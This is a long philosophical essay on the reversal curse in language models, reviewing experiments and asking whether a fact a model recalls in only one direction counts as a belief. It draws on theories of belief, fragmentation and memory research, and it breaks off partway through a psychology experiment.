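# The reversal curse and whether a fact recalled in only one direction is believed

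## What was found and what it is to believe something

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and gave its best-known example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

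We would ordinarily say that someone who answers the first of these questions believes something about how two people are related, and that belief should let them answer the other question too. The model answers the first but not the other. Perhaps it has no belief about the matter, or it has one that it can recall in only one direction, or there is no single answer to whether it has one. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing something about what happens in the model and having a view of what it takes to believe something.

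A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training changes and that persist between conversations. In next-token training, the model predicts each piece of a passage from the text before it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more probable. Models trained this way, including the GPT, Llama and Gemini models, are called autoregressive. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, and experimenters can use it to put a new fact into the weights. Information in a prompt, the text that a user types in, is called in-context, and it affects the answer without changing the weights.

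Suppose a model's training data includes the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A forward question, such as "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?", gives the name and asks for the description, in the same order as the training sentence. A reverse question, such as "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", gives the description and asks for the name.

### Invented facts learned in one order

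A proper test of reversal needs facts that appear in the model's training data in only one order. Ordinary facts are unsuitable because the web states them in both orders. For Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They randomly sorted the pairs of name and description into three subsets of 30 facts. In one subset the name always came first, and in another the description did. Facts in the third subset appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts of this kind can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 short documents in all.

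The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, on this collection. They then tested the models on each fact with ten question wordings that had not appeared in training, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched word for word. On forward questions, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, scored 50.0% for the facts with the name first and 96.7% for those with the description first. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description. On reverse questions, it scored 0.0% and 0.1% respectively. Picking at random among the 30 names of a subset would give about 3.3%, so the model did worse than a random guess within the right group. It also gave the right name no higher a log-probability (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to a piece of text) than a name drawn at random.

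The researchers acknowledge that some other set-up might have worked, but they tried many. Twenty combinations of training settings on a small GPT-3 model left reverse accuracy near zero, and so did a similar search on a model from Llama-1, a family that Meta released in 2023. They also trained a small GPT-3 model on about 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact. It reached 99.9% on forward questions for the description-first facts but stayed at 0.0% on all reverse questions. Prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains only a string of numbers placed before the prompt, did no better. Yet GPT-3 models reversed the statements almost without error when the prompt contained them, so it is hard to blame the failure on an inability to handle the inference.

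Experiment 3 used instructions instead of statements. The researchers trained three sizes of Llama-1 on 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer *Charlotte's Web*. One version of the training set gave the instruction as "Answer <question> with <answer>"; the other put the answer before the question. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also included the question followed by its answer, as a demonstration of the instruction being carried out. The other pairs served as the test. Models scored above 80% when the instruction had the question first and below 7% when it had the answer first. Even the lower score can be explained without any learning of the pairs, because the answers are related in meaning to their questions, and a model that repeats a plausible answer from its training will sometimes be right. Nobody believes or disbelieves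 an instruction, so this experiment is weaker evidence about belief than Experiment 1. It does show that the order of words in training is enough to cause the failure, even without the verb "is" or a logical inference from one statement of identity to another.

Fine-tuning is a brief intervention on a finished model and might leave only shallow traces, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography began with the person's name and then gave six attributes, including birth date, university and employer. For half of the people, the researchers also trained the model on reverse questions with answers, so that it could learn what kind of answer was required. They then asked reverse questions about the other half. Accuracy was near zero, even when they supplied all the attributes and asked only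 for a first name. Rewording and shuffling the biographies did not help, and neither did using larger models with fifty times as much data. The model had learned the facts, since one of the same design, trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, answered forward questions with an average accuracy above 96%. Reverse scores rose only when the training texts put some of the attributes before the name, so that the question no longer ran against the order of training. This is the strongest of the early evidence because the researchers controlled all the training data.

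*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) provides a different kind of evidence. Influence functions estimate how much adding a particular text to the training data would change the probability of a particular output. When a prompt described the first American president and the completion was George Washington, texts that gave the name before the description had far less influence than texts that gave the description first. The same pattern appeared in translation. When a model with 52 billion weights translated English into Mandarin, a text with each English sentence followed by its Mandarin version had an influence score of 0.116. The same sentences with the Mandarin first scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. These models were pretrained, so the finding isn't limited to fine-tuning. But the method only considers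 small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to transfer facts across word orders in a way their estimates would miss.

### Real people, and a flaw in the best-known figures

The figures that people most often repeat come from Experiment 2, which involved no training. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, and it came up with the celebrity 33% of the time. The scoring was generous. Since the model might name a brother or sister instead, the researchers asked ten times and accepted one hit. (The paper elsewhere gives 28%, presumably an average over the tries.)

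The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. GPT-4 answered 79% of the parent questions correctly, and only the pairs from those correct answers went on to the reverse test. Its forward score on these pairs is therefore 100% by construction, and it would score lower on almost any second test. If the researchers had instead kept the pairs where GPT-4 could name the child, the selection would have favoured the other direction. Some of the gap must therefore come from how they chose the pairs, but it is unlikely that all of it does. The researchers ran the same questions on GPT-3.5 and Llama-1 models, which had played no part in the selection, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but this cannot explain the Llama-1 results, because those models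 had no such training.

The other limit is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. The experiment bears on the reversal curse only if the training data contained many sentences that mention Tom Cruise before his mother and few that mention her first. That is a reasonable guess about the web, but only a guess, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Allen-Zhu and Li's observation that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time has the same weakness, and they offer it only as an illustration. The celebrity questions certainly do produce wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), a study of whether models take back wrong answers, borrowed the reverse questions because they produce so many.

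### Newer models

GPT-3, Llama-1 and the GPT-4 of 2023 are old models, and developers have since trained their systems to reason by writing out intermediate steps, often called "thinking", before they answer. The controlled experiment still gives the same result without that help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on forward facts alone. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, they report a success rate near zero on reverse questions, though a change to the training data could raise it.

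A larger and more recent model does no better. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 120 of the invented celebrities from Experiment 1. They also trained it to output names from the list without descriptions, so that it could not fail merely from lack of practice in producing them. With plain fine-tuning, the model still failed on reverse questions, and sixteen attempts at each question brought no improvement.

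The researchers then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, using worked examples from another model and a reward for correct answers. This helped the model find the answer indirectly. Asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the celebrities it could name, recalling that Cassidy Hammond designed a floating city, that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and so on, until one fitted. Each step is a forward recall, from a name to its description, so Chaudhry and colleagues deny that reasoning gives the model direct access to the fact from the description. Success on a single attempt stayed low, well below what the model managed with the facts in its prompt, because it must first come up with the right name and because it often misjudges whether a candidate fits. Still, this is a real change from Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that reverse search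 was impossible for their models even with written-out steps.

The reversal curse is milder for facts about the actual world. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two things. Forward questions ask for the one the article mentions second (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and reverse questions ask for the one it mentions first (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model had to answer correctly in most of eight tries for each of two wordings.

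The researchers also checked whether each model had stored the fact by giving it the article up to the crucial word and asking it to continue. GPT-5 passed this check for about 95% of the facts. With reasoning off, it correctly answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse questions about those facts. Turning reasoning on raised the forward score by 12 points and the reverse score by 19, which shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the thirteen models, though not in Google's small open Gemma models.

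The check for storage requires the same word as the forward question, which could have biased the comparison in favour of forward questions. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, stored or not, and the pattern held. A bias in favour of reverse questions is harder to exclude, because a reverse question often needs extra detail to have only one answer. For instance, a question about which film premiered at a certain festival has to mention the director, which is a strong hint.

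These scores alone don't show that the reversal curse has nearly gone, and the controlled experiments of the same year suggest it hasn't. Wikipedia's facts recur all over the web, many of them in both orders, and a model that has read both orders can answer both questions without reversing anything. A gap of nine points is compatible with a model that reverses facts fairly well, and equally with one that cannot reverse any but has read most of them in both orders. Without the training data, no one can tell which. The gains from reasoning are open to the same doubt, because a model may happen on the answer while working through related facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps a model produce single facts it otherwise fails to produce, but that intermediate facts it makes up along the way raise the chance of a wrong final answer.

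The controlled case is the useful one for asking whether a model believes a fact. In this case, a model trained on the fact in only one order answers the forward question reliably but does no better than chance on the reverse question.

### Three accounts of belief

Berglund and colleagues note that a model might infer "B is A" and still not produce it, because a language model learns to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true. They prefer to describe the result as a missed pattern. In human writing, a fact that appears in one order is likely to appear in the other as well, so a good learner that met the first would come to expect the second. This description does not use the word "belief". Anyone who wants to use the word has to say what it means, and philosophers have given three main answers. They developed these with people and other animals in mind, and the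 application to the reversal curse below is not theirs.

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have a stored inner state with that content, used in the right way. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, thought of such states as something like sentences in an inner language, which the mind can combine with others to draw conclusions and decide what to do. On this view, whether the model believes the fact depends on how fine-tuning changed its weights. The change may amount to a state that represents Daphne Barrington as the film's director, or only to a readiness to continue her name with certain words. The model's failure on reverse questions is evidence against such a state but does not prove it is absent, since the model may have the state without using it to answer a particular question.

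According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true, and no stored item is required. Gilbert Ryle argued for a view of this kind in the middle of the twentieth century, and Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a more recent version. A person who believes that Tereshkova was the first woman in space will say so when asked about her, will name her when asked who the first woman in space was, and will object to a book that credits someone else. These dispositions normally occur together, but a person could have some without the others. The fine-tuned model has only some of the relevant dispositions, so a dispositionalist has to decide how many, and which, are enough for belief.

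According to interpretationism, a system believes whatever an observer would attribute to it under the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour, meaning the one that makes the behaviour as a whole most reasonable. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the main sources of this view. An interpreter of the fine-tuned model would have to weigh its correct forward answers against its blank reverse ones, and weigh both against everything else it does, including how easily it reverses a statement given in the prompt. It is not obvious that one interpretation will be better than the rest.

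None of these accounts settles by itself whether the model believes the fact, partly because that question combines three separate ones. Does the model believe that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*? Does it believe that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington? And are these one belief or two? Writing the fact as "A is B" can hide how important the third question is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a study of a rival type of language model, points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. Reversing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" requires the converse relation, "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son."

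If the two sentences about Daphne Barrington express one belief, the model cannot have it under one wording and lack it under the other. Either the model has the belief, as its forward answers suggest, and has trouble retrieving it for reverse questions, or it lacks the belief and its forward answers need another explanation. If the sentences express two beliefs, the model may have one without the other, and the reversal curse is a failure to infer the second belief from the first, even though it plainly follows.

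## The view that the model lacks the belief

The claim that the fine-tuned model does not believe the fact has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the model has no belief about how Daphne Barrington and *A Journey Through Time* are related, only a tendency to continue her name with a certain description. In the weak version, the model believes that Daphne Barrington is the film's director but not that the film's director is Daphne Barrington.

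The strong version offers a simple explanation of the results. Training rewarded the model for giving the description after the name and never for giving the name after the description. If this left only a habit, we would expect good forward answers and reverse answers no better than chance, and that is what happens. A belief should make the right name at least somewhat more probable when the model is given the description, yet the right name is no more probable than a random one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, take a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea that makes the idea of a habit more exact. Some mental steps are content-specific, meaning that they lead from a particular input to a particular output because the two went together in the past, as when a model adds "cat" to "Curiosity killed the". Others apply one rule whatever the subject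 matter, as logical inference does. On the strong version, all of the model's forward answers come from content-specific steps.

But the model answered forward questions in wordings that had not appeared in training, so what it learned is not tied to one string of words. The strong version also does not follow from the fact that training only rewarded predicting text. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, draw a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth about some things as a by-product.

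The weak version is easier to defend. If giving the description on request is good evidence of the first belief, then failing to give the name on request is evidence against the second. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple definition, on which a model believes a proposition if it assigns that proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. A model with the reversal curse prefers the right description to others when given the name, but doesn't prefer the right name when given the description. By this definition, it has the first belief and lacks the second, provided that these really are two beliefs. But having a belief may require believing its obvious consequences, and in that case the model couldn't have the first belief without the second.

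### A belief without its consequences

Mrs T, whom Stephen Stich describes in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), is the best-known example of a belief cut off from its consequences. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 made a deep impression on her when she was young. In old age she lost much of her memory. She would promptly reply that McKinley was assassinated when asked what happened to him, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination is. Most people are reluctant to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, even though she could still say the sentence. Stich concluded that whether we attribute a belief to someone depends on what else they believe, which is a form of holism about belief.

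Stich's example is not about language models, but it suggests an argument about them. A state is the belief that A is B only if it is connected to the most immediate consequences of A's being B. "B is A" is as immediate a consequence of "A is B" as any. The model's state is not connected to that consequence, so it is not the belief that A is B. If this argument works, the strong version is true and the weak one is false, because the model cannot believe that A is B without believing that B is A.

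The strength of the argument depends on how many of a belief's consequences the model must also believe. Fierro and colleagues define a demanding kind of belief, "belief+", following Crispin Sartwell's claim that "no belief stands in isolation". To believe+ something, a model must assign it high confidence, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies its negation. The fine-tuned model fails the second condition, but so do people. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them, because some of the proofs are too hard for anyone. Fierro and colleagues also draw a weaker requirement from J. L. Austin's account of knowledge, which covers only relevant consequences and allows exceptions. "B is A" is certainly relevant to "A is B", but if exceptions are allowed, missing one consequence, even such a close one, doesn't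 settle whether the model believes "A is B".

The comparison with Mrs T depends on what else the model is missing. The reversal experiments did not test whether the model can conclude from Daphne Barrington's name that she works in film, or that she would know how to run a set. Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights do test for this kind of inference. After changing the team that Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether the model's answers about his league and country of residence change too. A model that could recite Barrington's description but draw no such conclusions would be very like Mrs T, but the comparison would be much weaker if the model could draw them.

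Even without that test, Mrs T's case differs from the model's in an important way. She no longer understood what an assassination is, so it is doubtful that she understood her own answer. The model has no comparable trouble with directors or films, and it reverses the same kind of statement when the prompt contains it. Mrs T also failed when the question gave her McKinley's name and asked only whether he was dead. The model fails when it has to supply a name that the question leaves out, and someone can fail at that while fully understanding the fact.

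The third step of the argument is also open to doubt. The model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained to reason could sometimes answer a reverse question by recalling facts in the forward direction, one after another. This shows that a fact learned in one direction can contribute to an answer in the other, which a habit of reciting would not explain unless the model could also reason with what it recites. It does not show that a model without such training could do the same.

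Holism can even support attributing the belief. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from the observation that language models answer questions. Answering makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the model answers has reason to accept that it has them. In the reversal curse, this supports attributing the forward belief. Anyone who denies that the model has this belief must explain why its correct reply about Barrington isn't really an answer, and its failure on a different question doesn't obviously show that.

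### Whether the model can think the reversed thought

A second argument concerns the structure of thought. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that someone who can think that Ann is happy must also be able to think that Ann is tall, if they know what it is to be tall, and that Ben is happy, if they can think about Ben. On this view, a thought is made up of abilities that the thinker can use again in other thoughts. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim about minds, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that neural networks, which include language models, either fail to explain this or explain it only by imitating older computer systems that work on symbols with a sentence-like structure.

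The reversal curse looks like a simple violation of the requirement that anyone who has a thought be able to recombine its parts. The model seems able to think about the relation starting from Daphne Barrington but not from the film. If the requirement is correct, perhaps the model had only the words and never had the thought.

But Evans's constraint and systematicity concern what someone can entertain, not what they believe or can recall. Anyone who believes that John loves Mary can understand the claim that Mary loves John, but they may think it false. Someone who has forgotten who directed a film can still understand the sentence that names the director. The relevant test is therefore whether the model can handle the reversed statement when given it, and it can when the fact is in the prompt.

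Fodor and Pylyshyn's example also involves a different kind of reversal. Swapping the names in "John loves Mary" gives a new claim that may be false, whereas "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" must be true if she is his mother. Systematicity requires that a model that can think that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother can also entertain the false thought that Cruise is Pfeiffer's mother, but not that it can produce her son's name from memory.

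Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought that inference is systematic, meaning that a mind that can make an inference from some premises can make the same kind of inference from others of the same form. This applies more closely to the reversal curse, because the model infers "B is A" from a premise in its prompt but not from what it learned in training. But people also reason from what they have in mind at the time, and someone who fails to think of a premise has not lost the ability to reason from it. For the argument to work, a stored belief must be available as a premise whenever it is relevant. Systematicity does not imply this claim about access to beliefs.

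There is other evidence that models can recombine what they learn. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which, for instance, a word appears only as a subject in the training data but as an object in the test. Models of the standard design do almost perfectly when the grammatical structures are familiar. They did very badly when the structures were new, although later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) reports that Iris Berent and Gary Marcus directed a version of the systematicity argument at more recent networks. It also reports a doubt about the argument's premise, since natural language may itself be only partly systematic.

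A better argument from Evans would appeal to the model's internal representations. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) conjecture that the failure occurs because a model's representations of a single concept are inconsistent and mixed up with those of other concepts. They link this to the binding problem, the question of how a system keeps together the features that belong to one thing. If they are right, the representation a model uses when it reads "Daphne Barrington" might differ from the one it would need to produce her name. Evans requires the same ability to be at work in both thoughts, so a model with two unconnected abilities would not meet his constraint.

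Success with facts given in the prompt would be weaker evidence against this argument, because the model can copy the name from the prompt. It has to keep track of which name goes with which description, but it may not need a single lasting concept of the person. This argument is the strong version's best use of Evans, but it rests on a conjecture about the cause of the failure, and Wang and Sun do not make the connection to Evans themselves.

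### Four conditions on a belief-like state

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make a state inside a language model count as a belief. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that affects what the model writes. Researchers search for such representations with probes, separate programs that take the model's internal state as input and are meant to detect whether it marks a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a candidate must meet, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They do not discuss the reversal curse, so what follows extends their conditions to it.

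Accuracy requires the marks to be right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs. Invented celebrities fit this condition badly, because the sentences about them are false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that, for models trained on artificial data, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the training. By that standard, the forward statement about Barrington is reasonable to believe, and so is the reversed one, since anyone who accepts the first has every reason to accept the second. A model that marked only the first as true would lose some accuracy, but one poor mark would not disqualify a representation that was right about most other things.

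Coherence is a more serious problem. The marks should agree for sentences that describe the same state of affairs. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example very close to the reversal curse: a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" as about "the dog is to the left of the cup". A model that marked the forward statement about Barrington as true and had no view on the reversed one would directly violate this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein note that for Donald Davidson and David Lewis, coherence is a precondition of having any beliefs at all. But Davidson requires beliefs to form a largely coherent system. A belief that cannot be reached from the other direction is a flaw in such a system, and a model may have many other beliefs that fit together well.

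The reversal experiments test whether the model can produce a missing name, whereas coherence concerns whether it internally classifies a complete sentence, with both the name and the description, as true or false. A model might fail to produce the name and still classify the completed sentence as true, so the experiments do not show that it violates coherence. If a probe did give different results for the two orders, the probe might be at fault. Herrmann and Levinstein found earlier that one well-known kind of probe, which had scored above 80% on common facts, fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations. They concluded that the probe had not found the model's beliefs in the first place.

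Uniformity means that one method of reading the marks works across different subjects. The reversal curse has little bearing on it unless the two orders of a fact need different methods, which is possible. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements in the space of a model's internal states differed between positive and negative statements about cities. If word order had a similar effect, the model would have two partial ways of tracking truth instead of one. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience, so failing to meet it would be poor evidence that a belief is absent.

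The last condition, use, requires that the representation help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Answering forward questions isn't enough to show this, since a habit would also produce the answers. Researchers test for use by changing the representation directly and checking how the model's output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain should give worse advice if someone alters its representation of the claim that umbrellas keep people dry. For Barrington, researchers could alter whatever marks the forward statement as true and see whether the model also changed its advice about, for example, whom to invite to a festival for directors. If only its recitation of the description changed, the strong version would gain a good deal of support.

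Together, the conditions fit the strong version poorly because they make a state more or less belief-like. A fact that the model uses in only one direction would count as less belief-like than one it uses in both. The weak version also fits poorly, because Herrmann and Levinstein want a technique that measures belief about the state of the world, whatever sentence describes it. If the two sentences about Barrington describe the same state of the world, a belief in one and not the other is a sign of a problem with the measurement or the belief.

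### Arguments that name the reversal curse

Philosophical work on belief in language models often relies on failures of consistency more general than the reversal curse. Millière and Buckner's survey covers belief and reasoning but does not mention the curse. The closest argument in it comes from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who accept that strong evidence exists for internal representations in language models but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers vary so much with the prompt. The reversal curse would be an extreme example of this variation.

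Some works that discuss the finding by name do not deny belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the finding under "Signs of shallowness", as evidence that what models learn from text can differ from human understanding. But it attributes the failure to how models store facts in training, because models can reverse facts given in the prompt and so grasp that the relation is symmetric. It concludes overall that models have a real but uneven understanding. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) finds it more likely that models recall poorly in the backward direction than that they merely imitate their training. Berglund and colleagues write of an apparent logical inconsistency in what models know, which assumes that models have some knowledge.

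The point about symmetry counts against the strong version more than the weak one. On the weak version, the model understands that "A is B" implies "B is A" but has never drawn that conclusion about Daphne Barrington.

### The same standard for people

The main objection to both versions is that a standard strict enough to rule out the model's belief would also rule out many human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent and require only that beliefs be coherent enough. Millière and Buckner describe a similar reply to the charge that models cannot reason. People, like models, are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and nobody infers that people cannot reason. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post by a machine-learning researcher, informally applies the reply to memory. The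 researcher recalls facts by searching for clues that lead to them, and does not think needing the right clue is peculiar to models.

Suppose a student who hears the name Vientiane can say that it is the capital of Laos, but can't name the city when asked for the capital of Laos. We would normally say that she has temporarily forgotten the name. It would be odd to say that she has no belief about Vientiane and Laos, and nearly as odd to say that she believes Vientiane is the capital of Laos but not that the capital of Laos is Vientiane. If failing one question in one direction were enough to remove a belief, people would lose and regain beliefs many times a day.

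This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the reverse score alone, but it does not show that the model and the student are alike. Berglund and colleagues mention that people also find backward recall harder, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one they report. The student also shows other signs of belief. She will probably recognise the name when she hears it, and she may object if someone suggests Phnom Penh instead. We call her forgetful because of these signs. If the model shows none of them when given the name and the description together, a defender of the weak version can apply the same standard to both and still deny that the model has the reversed belief.

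## The view that the model has the belief and can reach it from one side only

Many people who know the word "dreamt" cannot name an English word that ends in "mt". When told the answer, they may say they already knew it. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use this puzzle to argue that a person can have a piece of information and be unable to use it for a particular purpose. Anyone who can spell "dreamt" has all the information the puzzle requires. On their account, solving the puzzle only makes that information available for a new purpose, though they acknowledge that some philosophers will disagree. They based the example on Lawrence Powers's example about the word "deny" in "Knowledge by Deduction" (1978).

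The reversal curse might be a failure of the same kind. On this view, whichever question we ask, the fine-tuned model believes that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, but it can recall this only when prompted with her name and not with the film's title.

One of Elga and Rayo's examples closely resembles the reversal curse, though they do not discuss language models. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it but can't produce it. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

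They compare Jack's memory to a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse phone books", which listed entries by number instead of name, because a hacker with only a number could quickly find out whose it was. The two kinds of book contain the same listings and differ only in which questions a reader can answer without searching every page.

### Beliefs in separate parts

Fragmentation is the idea that one mind's information is divided into parts available for different purposes. Robert Stalnaker defended it in *Inquiry* (1984). He took beliefs to be dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the beliefs were true, and allowed that a person could be in several belief states at once, each producing its own dispositions.

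In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these things but never their contradictory combination, because he relied on different parts of his belief system in different situations and no part contained all three. When he finally put them together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

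Lewis wanted to explain how someone can have inconsistent beliefs without believing everything, since in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. The fine-tuned model's beliefs about Barrington are consistent, however, and "B is A" follows from "A is B" without a second premise. Lewis was inclined to think that each part of a belief system includes everything that follows from its contents, though he admitted that this strong claim would take some defending. If it is true, any part that includes the forward statement about Barrington also includes the reversed one, and the model believes both. The model would then fail the reverse question because that question does not bring the right part into use.

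Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, connected the organisation of memory with the theory of rationality. If memory has compartments, someone who fails to connect two things she knows may be neither irrational nor ignorant of either. Limited access can also be explained without dividing up beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article on why people miss consequences of what they believe, distinguishes fragmentation from an approach based on how thinkers process their representations. On a processing explanation, the model might have the fact in one place but need more steps to get from the film to the name.

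### An access table for Daphne Barrington

Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind with an "access table". Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a situation where the subject has to choose what to say or do, with the information immediately available to the subject in that situation. In Jack's table, the row for being given a name and asked for an apartment contains the fact about Beatrice Ogden, but the row for being given an apartment and asked for a name is empty.

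The table below does the same for Daphne Barrington, assuming that her name always comes first in the training texts. It combines results from different models trained on the same set of invented celebrities.

| Situation | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| Asked who Daphne Barrington is | She is the director of *A Journey Through Time* |
| Asked who the director of *A Journey Through Time* is | Nothing relevant |
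| Shown the description with four names and asked to choose | Usually, that the description fits Daphne Barrington |
| Told the fact in the prompt, then asked who the director is | The director is Daphne Barrington |

The multiple-choice row relies on *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, in which models usually chose the right name for facts of this kind. The row for a fact in the prompt would be the same for a model that had never trained on Barrington, so it shows that the model can make the inference, but not that it remembers anything.

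If every wording of a question had its own row, the table would just list the model's responses without explaining them. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows narrow enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. The forward row for Barrington does well by this standard, since it covers question wordings that did not appear in training.

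The table's rows need not match any components inside the model, and the information need not be written out anywhere in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who points out that some book buyers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. They see this neutrality as an advantage because it lets us attribute the same information to creatures with very different insides. Their example is a bar full of aliens, but the same reasoning would apply to a language model. The disadvantage is that we cannot tell from the table whether the model has stored a whole fact that is hard to reach or only a one-way route from the name to the description.

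### From access to belief

Elga and Rayo argue that an ordinary statement of what Jack believes cannot replace the table. If we say he believes the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. We also have to specify which question he is facing.

Someone might reply that Jack has no belief until he hears her name and then quickly forms one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack beforehand explains how easily he forms it. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If a stored memory does, we still have to say which questions prompt him to recall it. The same applies to the suggestion that the model forms its belief about Barrington only on reading her name. Its weights must already differ from those of a model that never trained on text about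 her, and a description of what it has learned should include that difference.

One simple rule for inferring belief from the table is that a subject believes whatever is accessible to it in at least one condition. Stalnaker relied on a premise like this in *Inquiry*, and Lewis later tentatively endorsed a similar rule for knowledge. By this rule, the model believes the fact about Barrington because the fact is accessible to it in the forward row.

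Elga and Rayo find the rule tempting but reject it because they think the relation between access and belief is too messy for any simple principle. Their rough guide, based on Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, is to attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with having it. One can therefore accept everything in the table for Barrington and still deny that the model believes the fact.

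### Words that people had stored but could not recall

Psychologists draw a similar distinction, which is supported by an experiment. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is still in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They asked whether people who fail to recall a word they have just heard have lost it or merely cannot retrieve it.

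They analysed results from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words from each category. Each category's name came before its words, so a student might hear "weapons" and then "bomb, cannon". The students knew they had to remember only the words. Half then received a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half received a sheet printed with the category names.

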